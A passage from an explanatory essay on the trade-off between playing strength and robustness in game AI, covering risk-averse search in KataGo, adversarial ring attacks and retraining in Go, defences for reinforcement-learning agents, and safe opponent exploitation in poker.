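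During a game, the search uses the optimistic policy for both sides. This gains about 40 to 90 Elo, depending on other settings, which is at least comparable to the gain from the two uncertainty changes of 2021. The developer does not know exactly why it works. One suggestion is that it leads the search to check surprising tactics.

Optimism does little harm at this stage because the search can still reject a suggested move. If the move is bad, the search wastes some visits, the move's estimated value falls, and the program plays something else. If the same optimism were applied to the final choice, the program would play moves like R in the table above. KataGo uses optimism to select moves to examine and caution to select the move it plays, and both have made it stronger. A result for "risk-averse search" therefore means little unless it specifies the stage at which the program is risk-averse.

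### Chess and similar games

A related experiment in chess used LCB to choose between players. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained a version of AlphaZero that contains a team of players. The players share one network, but an extra input sets which player it acts as, and all but one earn a reward during training for reaching positions unlike those of their teammates. When the team faces a position, each player can propose a move, and LCB or one of the other selection rules they tried picks one.

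Compared with ordinary AlphaZero, the team's best player was 30 Elo stronger, and the team with a selection rule was 50 Elo stronger. The whole method of combining players therefore accounts for about 20 points. Zahavy and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to specialization, since different players did better in different openings. A cautious selection rule can help here only because the players disagree, since near-identical players would have the same blind spots and propose the same moves.

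Another group of methods changes how the search treats the opponent's replies. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search averages over everything it has examined. Suppose that after move G, 90 visits go to replies that leave the program with a value of 0.60, and 10 go to a strong reply that leaves it with 0.20. The average is 0.56, so G looks better than a quiet alternative worth 0.50. A worst-case backup uses the value after the strongest reply, so G gets 0.20.

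Hybrid searches mix the two:

score = (1 − w) × average + w × worst case

With w = 0.2, G scores 0.488 and the program plays the quiet move. Calling this caution is a little misleading, because in a game without chance a good opponent will choose the strongest reply. A longer ordinary search would also send most of its visits to that reply and bring the average down, so the hybrid only gets to the right answer sooner.

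However, the worst case is very sensitive to noise. If the opponent has ten replies that all leave the program at 0.60, and the evaluator makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.52. With only two replies, it averages 0.57. This is the optimizer's curse applied to the opponent's choice of reply, and it makes the program undervalue moves that leave the opponent many harmless options. A hybrid should therefore help most in games where a single reply often decides the result and the evaluator is accurate on such replies. It can easily make play worse in games with many similar replies and noisy evaluations, so a gain in one game is poor evidence that a hybrid will help in another.

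Chess engines have also offered a setting called contempt, which makes a program avoid draws against weaker opponents. A simple version counts a draw as less than half a point:

score = chance of winning + c × chance of a draw

where c = 0.5 is neutral and a lower c means more contempt. Suppose one move leads to 30 percent wins, 60 percent draws and 10 percent losses against an equal opponent, and a sharper move leads to 45, 25 and 30 percent. The safer move averages 0.600 and the sharper one 0.575. Any c below 0.43 makes the program choose the sharper move. Against an equal opponent, a program that makes this trade in every game loses about 18 Elo.

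Against a weaker opponent, the sharper move may be better. If the safer move now gives 45 percent wins and 50 percent draws, and the sharper one 65 percent wins and 22 percent draws, their average scores are 0.70 and 0.76, a difference of about 53 Elo. An evaluator trained on self-play cannot account for this difference because its training games were between equals. Contempt roughly supplies the missing information about the opponent, but it weakens play when that information is wrong.

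Raising the value of a draw instead makes the program cautious about losing. It would choose the drawish move B in the earlier CVaR table only if it valued a draw at more than 0.66 of a win, so a designer who wants this much safety has to distort the scoring quite heavily.

Contempt may also affect robustness. KataGo's predicted errors rise in fights, and if chess evaluators are also less reliable in sharp positions, contempt steers the program towards the positions it evaluates least accurately. An ordinary weak opponent will struggle in those positions even more than the program does, but an adversary that knows where the evaluator fails may not.

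### What planners pay when the risk is real chance

Planning tasks with chance events measure the effect of caution on performance more cleanly than engine matches do, because no opponent's style can affect the result. *Beyond Expected Values* tests two cautious searches, CATSO and PATSO, which store a distribution of returns for each move instead of a single average. CATSO sorts the returns into a fixed number of bins. PATSO keeps the returns themselves and merges the closest pair when its list is full. Both score a move by its CVaR and add a bonus for moves they have rarely tried.

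The experiments compare them with three ordinary searches on five small tasks. Each search had between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, depending on the task, and each experiment used 50 random seeds with 200 evaluation runs per seed. The reported results cover the tail and catastrophes, but one task has rules simple enough to work out the average as well.

In that task, the agent can take a certain reward of 2 or go after a treasure that pays 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. The ordinary searches chose the treasure and failed in about 120 of 200 runs. CATSO and PATSO always took the 2. This raised the average of the worst quarter of outcomes from −10 to 2, a gain of 12. But the treasure pays 194 on average, so the cautious searches gave up an average of 192. An agent that judges each option by the average of its worst outcomes would prefer the treasure only if it counted more than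 the worst 61 percent.

*Beyond Expected Values* describes the ordinary searches as "competitive on expected return", which considerably understates their results on this task. The task is also artificial, because the researchers designed all five tasks so that the choice with the best average differs from the one with the best tail. They tuned the settings, including the degree of caution, separately for each task. The results show that the methods work as intended, but the size of the trade-off depends almost entirely on the payoffs the researchers chose.

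In a driving task, a cautious planner gives up much less on average. A stretch of lane always costs 4. A street costs 2, 3 or 5, with an average of 3.4, so moving from a street to a lane adds 0.6 on average and removes the chance of a 5. A highway usually costs 1 or 2 but costs 10 with probability 0.4, for an average of 4.8. Moving from a highway to a lane therefore saves 0.8 on average and also removes the chance of a 10.

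The two cautious searches gave quite different amounts of protection for the same computation, and which did better depended on the task. In the highway task, PATSO had no severe costs in its evaluation runs and cut the average cost of the worst 5 percent of trips from about 31.7 to 28.2. CATSO's average was 31.4, and it had 3.4 severe events per 200 runs, no better than the ordinary searches. CATSO did better in a betting task, where it went bankrupt about twice in 200 runs, compared with more than eight times for PATSO and more than 20 for the ordinary searches.

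Santos and colleagues ran a more practical test, in which a simulated robot packs five grocery items into bags. The penalty is 10 for opening a bag, 50 for crushing an item and 40 for spilling one. They used the entropic risk measure, which is close to the ordinary average when its caution setting β is small. With 5,000 search iterations per decision, the robot had 40 accidents in 500 episodes at β = 1 and 7 at β = 25. The 90 percent intervals are 30 to 50 and 3 to 11, so the reduction is clearly not due to chance.

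Crushes and spills added an average of about 3.5 to the cost of each episode at the low setting and 0.6 at the high one. Caution therefore reduced this cost by roughly 3 per episode, about 0.3 times the cost of opening a bag. If the cautious robot opened more than one extra bag every three or four episodes, its average total cost went up. It probably did, because otherwise a planner that mainly minimizes average cost would have packed the same way.

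Their simplest task lets us estimate how much caution raises the average cost. The agent chooses between a safe action that leads to a moderate running cost and a gamble that usually leads to a low cost but sometimes to a very high one. On a scale where the largest possible cost is 1, the almost neutral planner (β = 0.01) had an average cost of about 0.170. The cautious planner's risk scores were 0.2151 at β = 5 and 0.2188 at β = 25. If it took the safe action at both settings, extending the line between these scores to β = 0 gives an average cost of about 0.214. That is about a quarter higher than the neutral planner's average, although uncertainty in the neutral planner's figure means the true increase could be roughly 15 to 40 percent.

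### How the price rises with caution

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) reports both average and tail returns. The agent is not given the exact odds of its environment and learns about them as it acts. The cautious search optimizes CVaR by planning against an imaginary adversary, and the ordinary search is the same method without the adversary. Each search ran 100,000 simulations before the first move and 25,000 before each later one, over 2,000 evaluation episodes.

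In the betting task, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. In the driving task, it earns 80 for reaching its destination and loses points for the time it takes.

| Task | Search | Average return | Worst 20% | Worst 3% | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Ordinary | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Betting | CVaR, t = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 78.9 |
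| Betting | CVaR, t = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| Driving | Ordinary | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 | 74.4 |
| Driving | CVaR, t = 0.2 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 205.1 |
| Driving | CVaR, t = 0.03 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 255.7 |

At the milder setting, caution lowered the average return by 21 percent in betting and 24 percent in driving. Bad outcomes improved much more in driving, where the worst fifth of trips gained 6.3 points and the worst 3 percent gained more than 13. In betting, the worst fifth of results improved by only 3 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, and the very worst results did not improve.

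At the stricter setting, the bettor essentially stopped betting, keeping its 10 units and giving up an average profit of 49. Critics of cautious agents worry about this kind of passivity, but it is the right behaviour for this task's objective, because no betting strategy can guarantee more than the starting money when the odds might be terrible.

The first gains in protection may sacrifice much less average return than later ones. In the driving task, Rigter and colleagues also trained a cautious policy directly, without search, at t = 0.2. Its average return of 49.7 was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary search, yet it raised the worst fifth from 21.5 to 24.7. The cautious search raised the worst fifth by another 3 points but gave up 11 points of average return. Because these are different methods, the comparison doesn't show how average return changes as a single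 method becomes more cautious, but it does show that a designer can sometimes get half of the improvement with almost no loss of average return. In the betting task, the directly trained policy did lose average return, which fell to 46.7.

The table also understates how much strength caution loses under the definition used for games, which requires equal computation. The searches ran equal numbers of simulations, but the mildly cautious version took nearly six times as long in betting and almost three times as long in driving. With the same time limit, the ordinary search could have run more simulations, or the cautious one would have had to run fewer. How much that matters depends on whether the ordinary search was still improving at 25,000 simulations.

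Caution can also greatly reduce returns without protecting against bad outcomes if the planner misrepresents its uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues tested a planner that replaced the unknown odds of the betting game with their average, a 91 percent chance of winning each bet, and then optimized for the worst 3 percent of outcomes. Its average return was 15.7, compared with 59.4 for the ordinary search, yet its return in the worst 3 percent of outcomes was still zero. Even in the worst fifth of outcomes, it returned less than the ordinary search, 10.5 compared with 17.1.

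The mistake was to treat the bets as independent. Under the actual prior, most games strongly favour the agent and a few are nearly hopeless, so one loss makes another much more likely. The probability of losing the first three bets is about 3.5 percent. If each bet had an independent 91 percent chance of winning, that probability would be less than 0.1 percent, too low to matter to a planner that plans for the worst 3 percent of outcomes.

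A game program that treats its evaluator's errors as independent can fail in the same way, since similar positions tend to share the same mistake. The planners in these tests had a correct simulator or a correct prior, except for the one with the simplified odds. A Go program has to learn how its errors are correlated from games in which the most important errors may rarely appear.

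## Experiments that measure strength and exploitability in the same agent

Researchers have trained adversaries to expose KataGo's worst errors, added those games to its training data, and measured how well the defended program plays normally and how easily a new adversary beats it. Others have tried a hard-coded rule, a different kind of network, or more search. None of these studies varied how cautious the search was, so they are only indirect evidence about risk-averse search. They do give a basis for comparing how much playing strength it loses with how much other defences lose, and they show that a defence that looks complete can fail once an adversary trains against it.

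The safeguard that reduced playing strength the least was a rule about passing. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass. Before discovering the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

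The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. These results correspond to losses of about 31 and 27 Elo, and both fall outside the 95 percent margin for equal players, although Wang and colleagues call the two programs about equally strong. The rule protected the program completely against one attack but gave almost no protection against the ring attack, which Wang and colleagues found by training a new adversary against the patched program. That adversary won 95.7 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

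### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tried to use up the supply of attacks by repeating two steps:

1. Defend. The program continues its training, playing 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Training stops when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
2. Attack. The adversary continues its training against a frozen copy of the new program. Training stops when it wins most games at a target number of visits, or when its budget runs out.

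Nine rounds of defence produced a program called v9. A ninth adversary was then trained to beat it, and v9 had no training against this adversary.

Learning to beat a known adversary took relatively little computation. The nine rounds of defence took 282 days on a V100 graphics processor, while the attacks took 5,114 days, about 18 times as long. With at least 16 visits per move, each version of the program usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. In its last round of training, v9 won about 97 percent of its games against the eighth adversary.

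v9 did much worse against the ninth adversary, which won 59 percent of games when v9 used 4,096 visits and 42 percent when it used 65,536. This adversary had never trained against more than 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate versions of the program. These won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. The second adversary's method relied on a rule against early passing.

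All three adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The ninth adversary put a small, compact group of its own stones inside the ring, while some earlier ones used a large group. A person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against the others, but v9 had not learned such a general defense.

The retraining made the program harder to beat. The original ring adversary needed 10 percent of KataGo's training computation. The adversary that won 59 percent against v9 needed 26 percent of v9's, even with the computation used to train the first eight adversaries included in v9's total. Its training took 3.3 times as long as the original adversary's, but some of that time went into attacking earlier versions, so attacking v9 more directly may take less.

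### What the retraining cost

The hardened KataGo in the earlier Elo example, v9, came out about 115 points below the original. In a separate estimate based on games at many different visit counts, Tseng and colleagues put the gap at 107 points. If doubling the visits adds roughly 150 Elo, as Wang and colleagues extrapolated for an earlier network, v9 would need about 70 percent more visits to close the gap.

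The loss of 107 to 115 Elo reflects the whole training procedure, and it is hard to say how much of it came from training against adversaries. To simplify their software, Tseng and colleagues switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, including handicap games, random changes to the points that compensate White for moving second, and a mixture of short and long searches. They also trained under a single set of rules. Any of these changes could have weakened the program. But v9 also received self-play training that the original did not, which could have strengthened it. A control program with the same settings and extra training, but no games against adversaries, would have isolated the effect of those games.

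In a preliminary test, Tseng and colleagues briefly retrained the original program on ten mixtures of data, in which self-play made up between 25 and 99 percent. When self-play made up 80 percent or less, the program often lost much of its strength against a frozen copy of the original. At 95 percent or more, it learned to resist the adversary more slowly. They chose 90 percent of the data, which corresponds to 82 percent of games. The two figures differ because both players' moves in a self-play game go into training, so it yields about twice as much data on move choice as the other games.

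The share of self-play works much like the caution setting k in a search penalty, and with both, the loss of playing strength seems to grow steeply past a certain point. The 90 percent mixture didn't seem to reduce general strength in the short test, but after nine rounds the program was more than 100 Elo weaker. The missing self-play features may explain the difference, but small losses in each round could also have added up. A single short test of a mild penalty could similarly understate the loss of strength.

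### Lighter training and other networks

KataGo's developers used much less adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. As players found other versions of the attack, the developers added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

KataGo kept getting stronger while it trained on the attack positions. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 were both superhuman with only 64 visits, and that the later one was slightly stronger. These estimates don't isolate the effect of the attack positions, because no comparison network was trained without them, and the May 2024 network had a more efficient design and almost twice as much training computation as the original victim. Still, replacing a few tenths of a percent of the training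 games is unlikely to reduce strength much, since it removes so little ordinary data.

This training worked well against known attacks. In February 2024, the developers added positions from two new adversaries. One had won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits against the December network but only 3 percent against the May network. The other's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91 percent to zero, with no wins in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75 percent of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

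The table gives results for the ring adversaries trained or retrained to beat each program. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the program it attacked.

| Program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Adversary's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
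| KataGo, 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |
| v9 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |

The results for KataGo do not show steady progress after the first patch. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 days of additional training, compared with about 1,155 for the one that won 47 percent of its games a year earlier. This does not prove that the newer network was less robust, because luck plays a large part in whether an adversary finds a good line of attack, but it also does not suggest that a year of extra patching made KataGo much safer from new attacks.

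Another possible remedy is to change the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it works by combining information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that it had therefore learned a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer from scratch and estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits.

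An adversary retrained against the transformer still won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer was also slower to train and weaker for the same computation. A small convolutional network trained as a control was slightly stronger than a transformer with five times as many parameters.

The original ring adversary beat both kinds of network more often as they trained and became stronger. At a given strength, the transformer was perhaps slightly less vulnerable. The adversary may have done worse against weak networks because they had not learned the faulty shortcut that the attack depends on. But Wang and colleagues had trained it to beat a strong program, so its poor results against weak networks do not show that those networks are robust, and a new adversary trained against them might beat them easily.

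ResTNet (2024), which combines convolutional and transformer layers, offers some evidence that a design can improve both strength and robustness. Tseng and colleagues report that it beats a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and handles a set of ring positions better, though it still gets some of them wrong. They trained it on existing games rather than through self-play. The robustness result is limited evidence because it comes from a fixed set of positions, and v9 also did well against every attack it had already seen.

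### Search as a safeguard

More search is an unusual safeguard because it normally makes a program stronger against ordinary opponents too. But going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits multiplies the computation per move by 16, so someone with a fixed time limit has to buy faster hardware or use a smaller network.

How much extra search protects KataGo depends on the attack. The same 16-fold increase cut the ninth adversary's win rate against v9 by 17 percentage points, and cut the win rate of the adversary that beat the December 2023 network by 38 points. An eightfold increase almost eliminated the wins of the two adversaries that did well only at 512 visits. But the original ring adversary's win rate fell by only about 25 points when KataGo searched more than 2,000 times as many positions.

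The difference probably comes from how many moves ahead the loss lies. One of the adversaries that beat the December 2023 network used a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The loss follows within a small, fixed number of moves, so a deeper search finds it. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the search may detect the threat too late to save the stones.

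Tseng and colleagues propose a useful baseline for judging how much extra search helps against an adversary. They give a program more and more visits against a copy of itself fixed at 512, and measure how quickly its results improve. Against the strongest adversaries, each defended program needed more extra search to start winning than it needed to beat its own copy. Extra search therefore helped less against these adversaries than against an ordinary opponent of equal skill.

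They also built an 11×11 position in which more search corrects a mistaken evaluation. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning on average. At 2,048 visits this fell to 6.5 percent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the program evaluated the new position correctly at 512 visits, giving White a 1.7 percent chance.

Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players build decks and hide their hands from each other, allows a comparison between an agent that searches and one that does not. The champion program, ByteRL, picks its moves with a neural network, without search. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built an agent that samples possible opposing hands and decks, plans a whole turn, looks at one reply, and chooses the plan with the best average result. Because it averages over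 the samples, this is ordinary search rather than risk-averse search.

Under the official time limit, this agent won 51.35 percent of 10,000 games against ByteRL. Without search, the same network won 26.8 percent, so search was worth about 180 Elo. Rubin then trained an attacker against ByteRL and against two versions of the searching agent:

| Agent under attack | Result in direct play against ByteRL | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's peak win rate |
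|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search, 16 sampled worlds | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search, 64 sampled worlds | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The attacker won about 62 percent of games against the searching agent, which was roughly level with ByteRL in direct play, and 90 percent against ByteRL. If both sides have equal chances under perfect play, ByteRL's exploitability is at least 0.40 points per game, while the searching agent lost 0.12 points per game to the attacker it faced.

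The table's columns describe different experiments, so the bottom two rows are not evidence of a trade-off, even though the agent that did better in direct play also lost more often to the attacker. In direct play, both searching agents sampled 64 worlds and differed in what they assumed about the opponent's deck. In the attack runs, both knew the deck and differed in how many worlds they sampled. Rubin warns against comparing across the columns for this reason.

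Each agent also faced only one attack run, so the seven-point gap between the searching agents may be due to luck in training. The much larger gap between them and ByteRL does not isolate the effect of search, because ByteRL has a different network from Rubin's agent. Attacking Rubin's network with its search switched off would have been a better control. Rubin did not attack the tournament version, which searches much more, so exploitability was not measured for the agent with the best-measured strength.

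### Defences that hurt and attackers that miss

A defence can also do more damage than the attack it guards against. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested this in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. The attacker slightly alters what the agent observes, and the defence processes the altered observation before the agent acts. The tests involve no tree search and no opponent in the usual sense.

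A score of 1.0 equals the agent's performance with no attack and no defence. Under a simple attack, one landing agent scored 0.79 without a defence. Its score fell to −2.02 with a defence that replaces suspicious observations with the last one classified as clean. It scored 0.55 when observations were instead rounded to a coarser scale, and 0.81, slightly better than with no defence, when the last three observations were averaged.

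Averaging helped another landing agent more, recovering about 40 percent of what it had lost to a stronger attack. But it nearly halved the score of one highway agent, which the attacks had not harmed. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, which fits the landing results better than the driving results. Even the gains may be overstated, because the attacks targeted the agent's network and were not adapted to the defence.

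Cautious search could go wrong in the same way if its uncertainty estimate rises in positions that are unfamiliar but harmless. A program that avoids every unfamiliar position would play worse in ordinary games, whether or not the estimate also identifies the positions an adversary would exploit. This is a reason to test the cautious program in ordinary games before testing it against an adversary.

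Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained simulated walking robots to withstand altered observations and compared their method with five others. They attacked six defended agents with 432 versions of the same kind of learned attacker, each with different training settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence mostly differed from those that worked best against another. An agent can therefore look robust because the researchers tuned the attacker on a different agent.

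Their main comparison used 2,328 attackers per agent. This table shows the method with the highest ordinary reward in each task beside the one with the best result against its worst attacker:

| Task | Highest ordinary reward: ordinary / worst case | Most robust: ordinary / worst case |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 / −89 | 4,781 / 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 / 185 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

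Andam and colleagues' own method was the most robust in all three tasks, but its ordinary reward was 16 to 28 percent below the highest. All the agents compared had some defence, so these figures don't measure how much reward an undefended agent would lose by adding a safeguard. The researchers also chose the final settings for robustness, after discarding agents with poor ordinary results. Still, ordinary reward was a poor guide to the worst case. In two of the three tasks, the method with the highest ordinary reward had the lowest reward under attack.

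The Go results show that testing against too few attackers can make an agent look more robust than it is. At 4,096 visits, the ninth adversary won 59 percent of its games against v9, while two others won only 4 and 5 percent. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only those two, v9 would have looked almost immune at that setting.

### The missing experiment

Training adversaries against the same program at several levels of caution would settle the question, but none of the studies described here does this. The closest evidence comes from two features KataGo already has, LCB move selection and weighting by predicted error. The programs under attack in Tseng and colleagues' final training runs used both. The May 2024 network lost 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary trained under these conditions.

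So those two features together are not enough. We don't know how much they help, because there was no matching attack with them switched off. When Tseng and colleagues turned on LCB during the fourth round of attacks, the adversary's win rate in training fell, presumably because the program was playing better. But they had also just started training the adversary against a different version of the program, so LCB may not have caused the drop. Neither feature penalizes positions that the evaluator is likely to misjudge.

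Researchers could do a preliminary test without a new adversary by running an uncertainty estimate on recorded ring attacks and checking whether it rises while the program can still save itself. The pair of 11×11 positions that differ by one stone would be a good second check, since a useful estimate should be high for the ring and low for the broken ring. If the estimate fails these checks, a search penalty based on it is unlikely to work.

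The full experiment could go as follows:

1. Take one trained network and build four versions of its search, one ordinary and three with increasing penalties for uncertainty. Give all four the same time per move, so that the cost of estimating uncertainty counts against the cautious versions.
2. Measure each version's strength over several thousand games against a varied field of ordinary opponents.
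3. Train at least three new adversaries against each version, with equal budgets and different starting points. Record their win rates throughout training and at several visit counts.
4. Repeat the test with uncertainty values shuffled among positions. If this protects the program equally well, the benefit comes from playing differently and not from knowing where the evaluator is unreliable.

The standard attack predicts the victim's replies from its network alone, so its predictions would not reflect a penalty inside the victim's search. The adversary would still learn from the actual games, but it would plan for moves that the cautious program no longer plays, and could fail for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues also developed a version that simulates the victim's full search. It multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits, so it is practical only when the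 victim searches very little. Testing some cautious programs at low visit counts with this version would show whether the standard attack makes them look less exploitable than they are.

The compute required is high but feasible. Training three adversaries against each of four versions would take 12 runs. Two of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries needed 293 and 1,237 V100-days beyond their starting points. At that rate, the 12 runs would take roughly 3,500 to 15,000 V100-days, and the shuffled controls would add more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 V100-days for nine rounds of attacks. A smaller board would reduce the compute, but they recommend going no lower than 13×13 because the attacks they studied mostly stop working on smaller boards.

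The experiment would measure an Elo loss and a set of attack curves for each level of caution. A penalty that lowered playing strength by 30 Elo and made adversaries train three times as long would be a better trade than the retraining that produced v9. It would also have to beat the simplest alternative, giving the ordinary search the same extra computation.

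## Poker, where the price of safety has been measured directly

In poker, researchers can measure both sides of the trade between strength and robustness. They can compute exploitability exactly in small versions of the game and set bounds on it in large ones. The size of a win also counts, so the strength lost to safety is visible. An equilibrium strategy wins much less from a weak player than a strategy aimed at that player's mistakes. Most of the studies therefore start from a safe strategy and measure how much exploitability a player must accept to win more.

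### The price in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out the whole curve by hand. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the equilibrium strategy of playing all three equally often averages zero, while the best response, playing paper every time, averages 0.25. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game, so the worst-case loss is 1 per game.

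An obvious compromise is to play paper in a fraction w of games and choose at random in the rest. This gains w/4 per game but risks losing w, so the worst-case loss is four times the gain.

The player can do better by leaving rock at one third and moving probability only from scissors to paper. Against this opponent, scissors averages −0.25 and paper 0.25, so moving a probability of x gains x/2. The opponent's best reply wins only x, so a gain of g now carries a worst-case loss of 2g, half as much as before. This holds until the probability of scissors reaches zero, at g = 1/6. After that, paper has to replace rock, and each extra unit of gain adds eight units of worst-case loss.

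| Gain per game | Worst-case loss, mixing in paper | Worst-case loss, cheapest method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.167 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How much playing strength a program gives up for safety depends on the method as well as the game. If a developer finds that a safeguard lowers a program's rating by 100 Elo, that figure applies only to that safeguard, and another design might give the same protection with a smaller loss.

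### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to trace the cheapest curve in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Their method, restricted Nash response (RNR), has three steps:

1. Model the opponent. Watch it play, typically for 5 million hands, and count how often it folds, calls or raises in each kind of situation.
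2. Choose a number p between 0 and 1 that expresses how far to trust the model.
3. Solve a modified game. With probability p the opponent has to follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise it plays as well as it can. The player does not know which of the two it is facing.

The result is an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. In between, the strategy maximizes

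p × (winnings against the model) − (1 − p) × exploitability

so it takes on more exploitability only while each unit of extra winnings costs less than p / (1 − p) units. In the rock-paper-scissors example, that price is 2 at first and 8 later. The player therefore keeps choosing at random until p passes 2/3, then gives up scissors completely, and plays nothing but paper once p passes 8/9.

Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response (RNR) wins at least as much against the model as any strategy that is equally or less exploitable. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed playing the most profitable strategy within a fixed limit on exploitability, but finding that strategy took too much computation for poker. An RNR is such a strategy and can be found by solving an ordinary game, which took less than a day on one processor.

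For the main test, the researchers modelled seven poker programs and chose p for each so that the RNR strategy's exploitability was about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the bet size in the first two rounds, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand when the modelled program is the actual opponent.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium strategy | RNR | Best response |
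|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |

Against the first five programs, RNR gained about 63 percent of the extra winnings that a best response makes over the near-equilibrium strategy. Against A60 and A80, two failed experiments with glaring weaknesses, it gained only 24 percent. Even the cautious RNR player won at least 1.6 times as much as the near-equilibrium player against each of the seven programs, so perfect safety meant giving up substantial winnings against all of them.

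When the model was of the wrong opponent, the best responses lost 141 on average over all 42 mismatched pairings, while RNR won 45 and the near-equilibrium strategy won 64. Compared with the near-equilibrium strategy, RNR therefore won an average of 143 more when the model was right and 19 less when it was wrong. Without A60 and A80, the gain was 52 and the shortfall was almost zero. That last result slightly overstates RNR's robustness, because some of the remaining programs are close relatives, so the wrong model was often partly right.

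The exploitability figure is less certain than the winnings. Johanson and colleagues measured it in a simplified game that merges similar hands and has about 6.45 billion states, compared with nearly 10^18 in the real game. The true figure is probably higher, because an opponent in the real game can exploit differences between the merged hands.

They also tested the strategies on unfamiliar opponents. In matches of 1,000 hands, an adaptive player used whichever of four RNR strategies was doing best. It won more than the near-equilibrium strategy against two competition programs, though none of the four strategies was built from a model of either program. The same player did poorly against them when it chose among best responses instead. This is the study's best evidence that departing somewhat from safe play wins more against ordinary opponents, but two programs are a small sample.

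No real opponent will let itself be observed for 5 million hands. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, adapted the method to limited data by making trust in the model depend on how often each situation has been observed. Hidden cards also make modelling harder, because a player who folds doesn't reveal the cards behind the decision. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that existing methods fail to model even an unchanging opponent accurately in small two-player games.

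### Risking only what the opponent has given away

RNR accepts some exploitability from the first hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game over the whole match. The trick is to keep an account of the opponent's mistakes. It starts at zero and changes after each hand:

new balance = old balance + expected result of the hand − value of the game

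The player then uses the strategy that wins most against its model, as long as that strategy's exploitability does not exceed the balance. When the player cannot see everything the opponent would have done, it assumes the opponent would have played as well as possible in the unseen situations.

The account has to use expected results because actual winnings include luck. A player that risked its lucky winnings on risky strategies would lose some of them back to a good opponent. On unlucky days it would have nothing to risk and would only break even from then on, so its average over lucky and unlucky days would be below the value of the game.

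An opponent's mistakes allow safe exploitation only if they lose against an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every choice averages zero against the equilibrium strategy of playing at random. Even against someone who always plays rock, a strictly safe player must give up all the possible profit.

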